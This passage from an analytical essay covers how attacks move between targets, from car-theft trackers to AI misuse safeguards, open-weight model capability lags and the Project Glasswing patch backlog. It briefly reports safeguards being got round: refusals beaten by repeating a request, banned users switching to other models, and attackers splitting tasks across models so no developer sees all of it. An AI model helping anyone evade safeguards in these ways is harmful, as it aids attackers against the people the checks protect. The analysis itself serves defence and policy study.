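| Same models, other states | 42 | +52% (22 more) |
| Other models, covered states | 3,873 | −8%, not statistically significant |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +5%, not statistically significant |

About 18% of the prevented thefts therefore reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without coverage, mostly nearby ones. Thefts of these models rose by 156% in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of a covered state's capital, while the increases farther away were not statistically significant.

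The 18% is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states. The later version also found no clear shift of thefts to other models, but it could have missed one. If all 119 prevented thefts had moved to other models in the covered states, thefts of those models would have risen by only about 3%, and the estimate has a standard error of six percentage points. Convictions for all kinds of theft rose by around 10% in the covered states, just short of statistical significance. That might mean police caught more car thieves, or that some car thieves had turned to other kinds of theft.

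The 2008 draft includes a simple model of why the two countries' results differ. A thief steals a car if

*B* × (1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*

where *B* is what a chop shop pays for the car, *P* the chance of getting caught, *J* the cost of going to prison and *C* the effort of the theft. If trackers are hidden, the thief has to assume the same *P* for every similar-looking car, so each new tracker slightly raises the risk of stealing any of them. If thieves know which cars have trackers, *P* rises only for those cars. The shortage of stolen cars of that kind can then raise *B* for the unprotected ones, which makes them more attractive.

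Visibility also affected who would pay for the device. In the United States, buyers had little reason to pay for a benefit that mostly went to others, and sales were low. In Mexico, Ford paid for Lojack because it hoped an exclusive feature would sell more cars. But the models with Lojack didn't gain market share, and Ford ended the programme in 2006.

### Guarding one target against terrorists

Unlike car thieves, who want a particular kind of car, a terrorist group may accept any of several targets. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) models a group that divides a fixed amount of resources among *N* targets. An attack on a target succeeds with probability *ρ*(*s*, *r*), which falls with the target's protection *s* and rises with the resources *r* that the group spends on it. The group shifts its resources until the last euro spent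 on each target is equally productive.

If one target adds protection, attacking it becomes less productive, so the group moves some resources to the others. With identical targets, each of the other *N* − 1 receives an equal share. The owner's own risk changes by

*ρ*ₛ + *ρ*ᵣ × d*r*/d*s*

The first term is the lower chance that an attack of a given size succeeds. The second is the benefit of facing a smaller attack. Both lower the owner's risk, but the second disappears when the risks to all targets are added up, because the resources attackers move away from one target are equally effective against the others.

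Suppose a guard post costs €30,000 and lowers the owner's chance of losing €1 million by five percentage points. Two of those points come from attacks failing more often, and three come from attackers choosing other targets. The owner saves €50,000 in expected losses and builds the post. All the owners together save only €20,000, so the post isn't worth its cost even though it lowers the total risk. Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that owners would spend efficiently if they treated terrorism like an earthquake, whose location doesn't depend on anyone's precautions.

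*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) considers a more extreme case, in which a single attacker strikes one of *n* targets. If each target costs *c* to protect fully, protecting them all costs *n* × *c* but prevents only one loss. With ten targets that cost 1 each to protect, full protection is worthwhile only if each target is worth at least 10. The paper finds that defenders systematically overinvest unless the targets are very valuable, because each wants to be better protected than the rest.

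Lakdawalla and Zanjani doubt that taxing private protection would work, because sniffer dogs and background checks on staff also serve other purposes, and a government couldn't identify every measure it wanted to tax. They propose subsidising terrorism insurance instead, so that targets buy more insurance and less protection. Police and other public protection can also help, because they lower the risk without sending attackers to someone else. But if public protection makes private guards more effective, targets may hire more of them and displace more attacks.

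These results assume that protection doesn't change the terrorist group's total resources. If protection made terrorism less rewarding and funding fell, every target could benefit. Sponsors might instead take new fences and guards as a sign that the attacks were working, and give more. Lakdawalla and Zanjani think fixed resources are a reasonable assumption for global terrorist groups, which may see no alternative to violence. Their model shows the direction of the spillover but not its size.

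### What sends attackers elsewhere

In the terrorism model, hiding the protection stops the redirection completely. Attackers who know only the average level of protection have no reason to prefer one target to another. Data on Mexican cars suggest that this can work even when some targets are unprotected. After a free first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see which owners had stopped paying. The programme lowered theft risk by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second, so owners who had stopped paying probably still benefited from those who continued.

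Displacement also requires another target that suits the attacker about as well. The Mexican results fit a market for spare parts, in which a thief who needs parts for one model can't use another and looks for the same model in a nearby state, whereas a gang that wants a getaway car can take almost any model. For computer attacks, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which need not be the weakest. A moderately well-defended bank may attract them more than a poorly defended organisation with little to steal, so better defences at the bank would mostly endanger other banks. AI models of similar ability are also close substitutes for attackers who can switch between them.

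Some measures stop attackers instead of diverting them to other targets. When police close a chop shop, it can no longer buy stolen cars, whether or not the cars have trackers. Patching a flaw in shared software likewise removes an opening that attackers could have used against every user. A lock does neither, so a burglar who can't open it can still try another house.

Displacement also depends on attackers having limited time or money. The terrorist group can't spend the same hour on two targets. The attack tool described earlier, which hijacks exposed AI servers and scans for new victims, is less constrained. If trying one more server takes almost no time or money, securing one server frees little effort for attacks on the rest. Such automated attacks may therefore cause less displacement than attacks that take a skilled person days, even if they cause more harm overall.

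A single defence can both help and harm others. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and Overvest, 2019) models organisations that hold one another's confidential information. Better security at one organisation may divert an attacker to another, but it also protects the information that others have shared with it. The organisations overinvest in security when they share little information, because the diversion effect is then larger, and underinvest when they share a lot.

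One organisation's options can also differ in how much risk they remove and how much they move to others. *The Adversarial Discount* argues that organisations spend too much on defences that make them less attractive targets than their neighbours, and too little on pooling warning signs of attacks, which no organisation can do alone. The claim about overspending follows from the paper's model of how attackers choose targets, but the claim about pooling is weaker because it extends results for a single defender by analogy.

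### When only part of the risk moves

Partial displacement can leave a private defence worthwhile for the group while making it much less valuable than it appears to the buyer. Return to the 100 firms, and suppose that some share of the loss each firm avoids falls on the other 99. In thousands of euros, the costs are:

| Share of avoided losses that moves to other firms | Remaining losses | Total cost, including 300 for defences |
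|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 500 |
| 18% | 344 | 644 |
| 50% | 600 | 900 |
| 62.5% | 700 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,300 |

With no defences, the firms would lose 1,000. Private defence therefore helps the group as long as less than 62.5% of the avoided losses move. Each firm would buy it in every row, though, because it pays 3 to avoid 8 and ignores what happens to the others. Even at 18%, the figure from Mexico, private defence costs 644, compared with 350 for the safeguard at the source. (That 350 would also rise if attackers could switch to a model without the safeguard.)

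Electronic immobilisers reduced total car theft in Europe, even though some thefts moved to other cars. The device stops an engine from starting without the right key, and EU rules required one in every new car. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimate that it reduced car theft by about 40%, after subtracting thefts that moved to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700. A buyer deciding alone whether to pay the €50 would have had no reason to consider the thefts that moved to other people's older cars.

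## Safeguards on one AI model when attackers can use another

A criminal who can't get help from one AI model can try another. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect dangerous questions or answers, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and banning accounts that break the rules. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

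Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights can never again monitor every user, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Trained refusals remain in the published weights, but they may be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's test tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

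Blocked users may give up. They may also try the same model again, perhaps from a new account, and lose hours or weeks doing so. Or they may take the request to a different model.

### How switching weakens a safeguard

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse model A, and its safeguards block 950 of them. Of those 950, 190 give up and 760 try again with model B, which is just as capable. If model B has no safeguards, all 760 succeed there. With the 50 who got past model A's safeguards, 810 people succeed in total, compared with 1,000 if neither model had safeguards. Model A's safeguards therefore reduce successful misuse by only 19%, even though they block 95% of the people who try to misuse model A.

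If model B also blocks 95% of attempts, only 38 of the 760 succeed there. The total is then 88, and misuse has fallen by 91%.

In general, let *b* be the share of attempts that model A blocks, *s* the share of blocked users who switch to model B, and *b*′ the share of their attempts that model B blocks. Misuse falls by

*b* × (1 − *s* × (1 − *b*′))

The example's values, *b* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.8, are invented. Real values would differ between an amateur and an intelligence agency. The users who reach model B are also the persistent ones, so model B may block a smaller share of them than of its ordinary users.

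The formula also shows why developers' safeguards are complements, meaning that each prevents more misuse when the other is stronger. Blocking one more percentage point of attempts on model A reduces misuse by only 0.2 points if model B has no safeguards, but by 0.96 points if model B blocks 95% of attempts. In the example of the 100 firms, if one developer had refused to adopt the safeguard at the source, the safeguard might have cost nearly as much and achieved far less.

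### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The formula assumes that the other model is equally capable. For attackers who switch to an open-weight model, this is usually true only after a delay, because the best closed models are ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured the delay with an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months.

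The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests could overstate the gap, because people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

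Closed developers also have unreleased models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that US companies spend months testing a model before release, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. Comparing release dates therefore makes the Chinese companies look closer to the frontier than they are. For misuse, though, release dates are usually the right comparison, since an attacker can't use an unreleased model without stealing it or getting special access.

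A model can be good at mathematics and poor at breaking into networks, so cyber capabilities are a separate question. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months came from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need a security expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The other test used simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

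| Measurement | Capabilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open-weight models released January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. AISI's two figures suggest that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. But AISI warns against projecting this forward, because two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

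### Why the lag matters more for some attacks

The lag varies widely by task, which an average doesn't show. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. On the 20-hour simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

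These results can go into the formula. Let *q* be the chance of success with model B, for a user whom it doesn't block, relative to the chance with model A. Successful misuse then falls by

*b* × (1 − *s* × *q* × (1 − *b*′))

We again use the invented values *b* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.8, and set *b*′ to zero because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in these tests.

| Task | Relative success *q* | Fall in successful misuse |
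|---|---|---|
| Tasks that both models always solve | 1 | 19% |
| Completing the simulated network attack | About 0.15 | About 84% |
| Running code of the attacker's choice through V8 | 0 | 95% |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate *q* precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The differences between the rows are still large enough to matter. A safeguard on the best closed model can prevent most of the attacks that only this model makes possible, but it hardly affects those that an open-weight model can help with just as well.

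For the easier attacks, an attacker who had used a closed model out of habit might save money by switching after a ban. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The table also goes out of date quickly. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI has since published Kimi K3's weights. The next open-weight model may succeed where Kimi K3 failed.

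### What a few months' delay is worth

A lead developer's safeguards can keep a new capability from most attackers until an open-weight model matches it. That lag is therefore roughly the longest the safeguards can delay attackers who are willing to switch models. The delay is shorter if another closed model is equally capable and poorly protected, because attackers can switch to it immediately.

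AISI describes this time as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. What it is worth depends on how much they do with it. Suppose a new capability would let attackers cause €100 million of damage in its first month, and each month of preparation lowers the monthly damage by €10 million. If attackers and defenders get the capability at the same time, the damage is 100 in the first month, 90 in the second and so on, for a total of €550 million over ten months. A head start for the defenders changes the total as follows:

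| Defenders' head start | Total damage |
|---|---|
| None | €550 million |
| 4 months | €210 million |
| 7 months | €60 million |
| 10 months | None |

The first months of the lag prevent the most damage, because defenders are least prepared then. With these invented numbers, a four-month lag prevents over 60% of the damage. But if defenders start work only when the attacks begin, the total damage is €550 million however long the lag is, and the safeguards only postpone it.

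Defenders also need access to the capability during the head start. Hugging Face lacked that access in July, when guardrails blocked it. A developer can partly avoid this problem by giving vetted security teams fewer restrictions than the public. But Z.ai's partners had only two weeks with GLM-5.3, and Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over the model afterwards.

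Fixing a software flaw doesn't protect users until they get the fix. Firefox's developers publish code changes before they ship the update containing them, so an attacker can study a fix while users are still exposed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Preparing for such attacks includes shipping updates faster, which the software's maker can do alone, and installing them, which every user or organisation has to do.

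Some safeguards may survive for a while after a model's weights become public. A company that hosts the model can still monitor its customers and ban some of them, but customers can switch to another host or, if they have suitable computers, run the model themselves. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

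### Evidence that blocked users switch

Some developers publish threat reports on the accounts they have banned and what the users were doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes an unusually clear case of a refusal that failed to stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. But the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on this kind of work, and those reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers. An organisation of that size could have planned the campaign with one of those models or with no AI at all.

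OpenAI has noticed attackers increasingly using several models. One case in its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) involves Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The same accounts researched how to automate more of this work with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned them but could not confirm whether they went ahead with the automation or which model they used.

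In another case, an influence campaign, probably of Russian origin, returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and had it write prompts that seemed to be meant for a different company's video model. Attackers can also split a task across models so that no single developer sees all of it.

OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same group. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) takes this to suggest that the group was using both companies' tools. The group could also have lost its OpenAI accounts and then moved to Anthropic's model, Claude. It is hard to tell which happened without knowing when the group first used Claude.

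OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published its findings. OpenAI also shares technical signs of malicious activity with industry partners, which can help them recognise a banned user who arrives from ChatGPT. In the formula, this raises *b*′. A ban that would have achieved little alone can then make it harder for the attacker to use other closed models, though it doesn't stop them from running a model on their own computer.

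These cases show that some attackers use several models and that at least one operation went ahead despite a refusal, but they aren't enough to estimate *s*. When OpenAI bans an account, it normally can't tell whether the user gives up or moves to an open-weight model, because the user disappears from its data either way. Attackers who start with an open-weight model never appear in that data. The published cases also overrepresent large, persistent groups, which are more likely to switch models than people who misuse a chatbot on impulse.

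The reports are also the companies' own assessments. In several of its 2025 cyber cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources. If that assessment is correct, banning those attackers from ChatGPT did little to reduce their abilities. The bans may still have slowed them down, because OpenAI also found that some were using ChatGPT to do familiar work faster.

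### The marginal-risk argument

A model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. If another model offers the same capability, a safeguard arguably prevents no harm and only hinders legitimate users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. A crude block on scam-related questions could therefore hurt potential victims more than scammers, who could use another model.

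Supporters of open-weight models also argue that wide access helps defenders. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, which runs much of the world's computing infrastructure. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

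In the formula, a safeguard is useless only if every blocked user switches to the other model (*s* = 1), that model is just as good for the task (*q* = 1), and it blocks nobody (*b*′ = 0). These conditions may nearly hold for a skilled group using AI for routine programming. They are much less plausible for a new capability that exists only in the best closed models, or for users who give up easily. Even in the unfavourable example with *s* = 0.8, the safeguard stops 190 of 1,000 attempts.

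The argument also assumes that other developers' behaviour is fixed, although they may be using the same argument. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and 500 of the 1,000 people start with each. As before, a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts, and 80% of blocked users try the other model. If only one developer adopts a safeguard, it stops 95 attempts. If both do, the safeguards stop 912, so adding the second stops another 817.

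Now suppose that each safeguard costs its developer as much as the harm from 200 attempts. Neither developer will add a safeguard first, because one safeguard alone would prevent too little misuse to justify its cost. If both had safeguards, neither would want to remove its own. This is true even if both developers care about all the harm, including harm to strangers. Each needs to know what the other will do, which is a different problem from getting them to care about other people's losses.

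The argument has another weakness when models keep improving. Suppose ten models appear one after another, and each raises the share of attacks that succeed by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each developer can say its model adds little, but together the ten releases raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Developers make the argument true, but pointing that out doesn't help once they have published the weights. Two closed developers can still add safeguards to their current models, but nobody can recall every copy of GLM-5.2. For anyone who runs a private copy, *b*′ will stay near zero for the capabilities that model has. If restrictions on those capabilities mainly obstruct defenders, a developer could reasonably relax them while keeping restrictions on capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

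Rules that cover only closed models leave the same gap. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far. With *s* = 0.8 and an equally capable open-weight model that blocks nobody, raising a closed model's blocking rate from 90% to 95% reduces misuse by one percentage point. If the open-weight model could somehow block half of the attempts that reach it, misuse would fall by another 38 points. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. To work for a given model, such a rule would have to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

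## Defences built by the likely targets of AI-enabled attacks

Once a capable open-weight model is public, restrictions on other models can't keep its capabilities from attackers, but the organisations they target can still make the attacks fail. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation: reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

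The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised phishing emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff names and contact details private. Defence makes the attempt fail, through staff training or limits on who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, remedy reduces the damage. For example, an arms manufacturer could keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of stolen files can't trust them. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, avoidance and defence are self-protection, and remedy is self-insurance.

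### The case for relying mainly on these defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. A phishing attack has many steps that look harmless separately, and only the attacker's software shows how they fit together. A model that refused every step would also refuse marketers. Email filters and browser warnings act on the attack itself, and they already stop phishing emails that people write by hand.

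Restrictions on models also get harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first monitor large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

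Defenders can use AI too. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until it fails and reveals a flaw. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but they became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Restricting AI models could therefore take a useful tool from defenders while determined attackers trained their own.

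Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions can create a single point of failure. If a few companies control all the powerful models, a flaw in one can expose every application that uses it. A society that relied on restrictions has few other defences if a model's weights leak. Email filters and controls on dangerous materials work whether or not an attacker used AI.

Much of this argument depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet briefly favoured attackers so heavily that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They think AI may disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders again. Society recovered from those early attacks, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could be permanent, and adapting afterwards would not help with those.

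Toner thinks defenders should make the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and the lag of open-weight models makes it end later. She supports modest delays in releasing models to lengthen it further. But she doubts that adaptation will be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is even less hopeful about AI systems escaping human control, because nobody has experience with that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about loss of control. They expect secure infrastructure and existing controls on important decisions to contain misbehaving AI systems too, assuming that people keep those controls in place as AI improves.

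Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where defences belong, someone has to pay for them. They oppose restricting models, but their programme needs governments to pass laws, provide money, build early-warning systems and spread information, so that no hospital has to protect itself alone. Bernardi and colleagues similarly note that fewer pedestrians die than in the past partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because pedestrians take more care.

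### What one target's defence does for others

Defences outside the model differ in whether they help other potential victims, do nothing for them or expose them to more attacks.

| Defence | Who adopts it | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing shared software | The software's maintainer | Protects every user who installs the repair |
| Sharing warning signs of an attack | Organisations that notice them | Helps others recognise the same attacker |
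| Keeping offline copies of records | The owner | Small, unless others depend on the owner's services |
| Firewall that blocks unwanted connections | The owner | May send the attacker to someone else |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The DNA supplier | Protects everyone, if the customer can't buy elsewhere |

Repairing shared software also reduces the risk to its other users (a filterable risk), while a firewall can divert attacks to other targets (a transferable risk). DNA screening by one supplier can prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on whether other suppliers also screen.

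Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues list this screening among the measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, screening can hinder an attacker who already has the instructions, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Suppose ten suppliers sell DNA and nine screen perfectly. If dangerous customers pick a supplier at random and give up after one refusal, screening stops nine in ten of them. If they keep trying, it stops none, because the tenth supplier fills every order. Users blocked by one chatbot can switch to another in the same way. But unlike a downloadable AI model, a DNA supplier is a business that a government can inspect, so a rule that covered the tenth supplier would close the gap. If that supplier were abroad,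 its own government would have to apply the rule.

### Early access to a stronger model

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.

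According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind large websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic and its partners reported these figures themselves, and the partners had not published most of the details because doing so before users update would help attackers.

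Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. That choice makes sense for reducing total risk, because one repair by Mozilla protects everyone who installs it. The first group included few organisations in power, water or healthcare. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including some in those sectors. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

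A local hospital or school doesn't come close to that threshold. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, so its roughly 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, and also want AI-assisted test attacks for schools, hospitals and small businesses.

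Lacking access to Mythos Preview matters less for flaws in widely used software than for flaws in an organisation's own systems. A small clinic gets Mozilla's repairs without using the model itself, but no partner will check the clinic's badly configured server or the booking system that a local programmer wrote for it. For those, it has to rely on publicly available models and on whoever looks after its computers.

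### From a discovered flaw to an updated computer

A software flaw remains dangerous to a user until someone has confirmed it, written a patch to fix it and released the patch, and the user has installed it. In Project Glasswing, finding flaws is now easier than completing these later steps. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

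| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Software projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, although the share of flaws that were patched doubled. At the average pace between the two dates, about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if nobody reported another flaw.

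The backlog overstates the number of open security holes. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers also patch some flaws without announcing it and leave others unpatched because the affected code is hard to reach. The comparison between the two dates is also inexact. Anthropic removed duplicate reports from its November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), and the May figures may still include some.

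In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. One of the explanations Anthropic had given in May was that maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most reports were still within that period. By November the 90 days had passed for the reports counted in May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch after more than five months.

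A shortage of people explains more of the delay. Mythos Preview and other Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to their not having to go through volunteers.

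Waiting is risky because other people can find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's published records, found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers with a comparable model could find the same flaws without telling the maintainer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched when Anthropic calculated it, so it leaves out the slowest cases. By convention, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users can update. A flaw handled on that schedule becomes public about two months after maintainers learn of it. But the patch itself can reveal the flaw earlier, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Anthropic's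 totals count released patches, which it notes users may not have installed.

Large organisations have staff who test and install updates. A clinic whose only technician comes once a week stays exposed for longer. Releasing patches faster can even increase the clinic's risk, because each patch reveals to attackers another flaw that the clinic has not yet fixed.

### Small organisations and poorer states

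Small organisations can end up with most of the losses even when every organisation makes a sensible decision about its own protection. Suppose a large hospital expects to lose €100,000 to break-ins and 20 clinics expect to lose €3,000 each. A defence costs €5,000 and removes 80% of its buyer's expected loss. The hospital buys it and avoids €80,000 in expected losses. The clinics don't buy it, because each would avoid only €2,400. If half of the loss the hospital avoids moves to the clinics, their combined expected loss rises from €60,000 to €100,000, while the hospital's falls to €20,000. Each clinic now expects to lose €5,000, but the defence would prevent only €4,000 of that, so it still isn't worth buying.

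| | Before the hospital's purchase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's expected loss | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| Each clinic's expected loss | €3,000 | €5,000 |
| Total expected loss | €160,000 | €120,000 |
| Clinics' share of the total | 38% | 83% |

The hospital's purchase is good for the group, since it costs €5,000 and cuts total losses by €40,000, but every clinic is worse off. A clinic still wouldn't buy the defence, because it would now spend €5,000 to save €4,000.

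A shared service could change this. If one security team could give all 20 clinics the same protection for €40,000, each would pay €2,000 and save €4,000. Someone would have to organise it, such as an association of clinics or a health ministry. (The example assumes that attackers find clinics worth attacking. A gang that only wants large ransoms might look for another big hospital instead.)

The same calculation can apply to states. Where wages are low, a day without hospital computers may cost fewer euros, but the country may still have to pay international prices for security software and experienced specialists. A defence that pays for itself in a rich country may therefore not pay for itself in a poor one, even if the attack would cost the poor country a larger share of its income. Some governments also can't raise the money for defences that would pay for themselves. The *Societal Capacity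 Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could cope with shocks from AI, treats the distribution of such resources as something public policy shapes. A subsidy or shared service for the clinics would be such a policy.

Early-access programmes could widen the gap between rich and poor countries' defences if they included only large organisations in rich countries. They narrow it when partners fix software that poor countries also use, though how much depends on whether hospitals there can install the fixes.

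### Harms that no target can prevent alone

Some harms reach people through services or neighbours they don't control. A hospital can buy generators in case of an attack on the power grid, but it can't restart the grid, and it will run out of fuel if the blackout lasts. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that, before an attack, cities plan and practise how they would restore power.

An engineered epidemic is harder still for one target to handle. A hospital can store masks for its own staff, which also protects their patients and families. But it is far too expensive for one hospital to develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, or to monitor a whole country for unusual outbreaks, though everyone would benefit. Toner lists both among the measures to take before AI makes such attacks easier.

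Elections have a similar problem. A candidate can deny that a fake video is real, and a careful voter can check its source, but neither can stop other voters from believing it. If many people stop trusting recordings, a politician can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. For extreme cases, Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning the election, which only public authorities can do.

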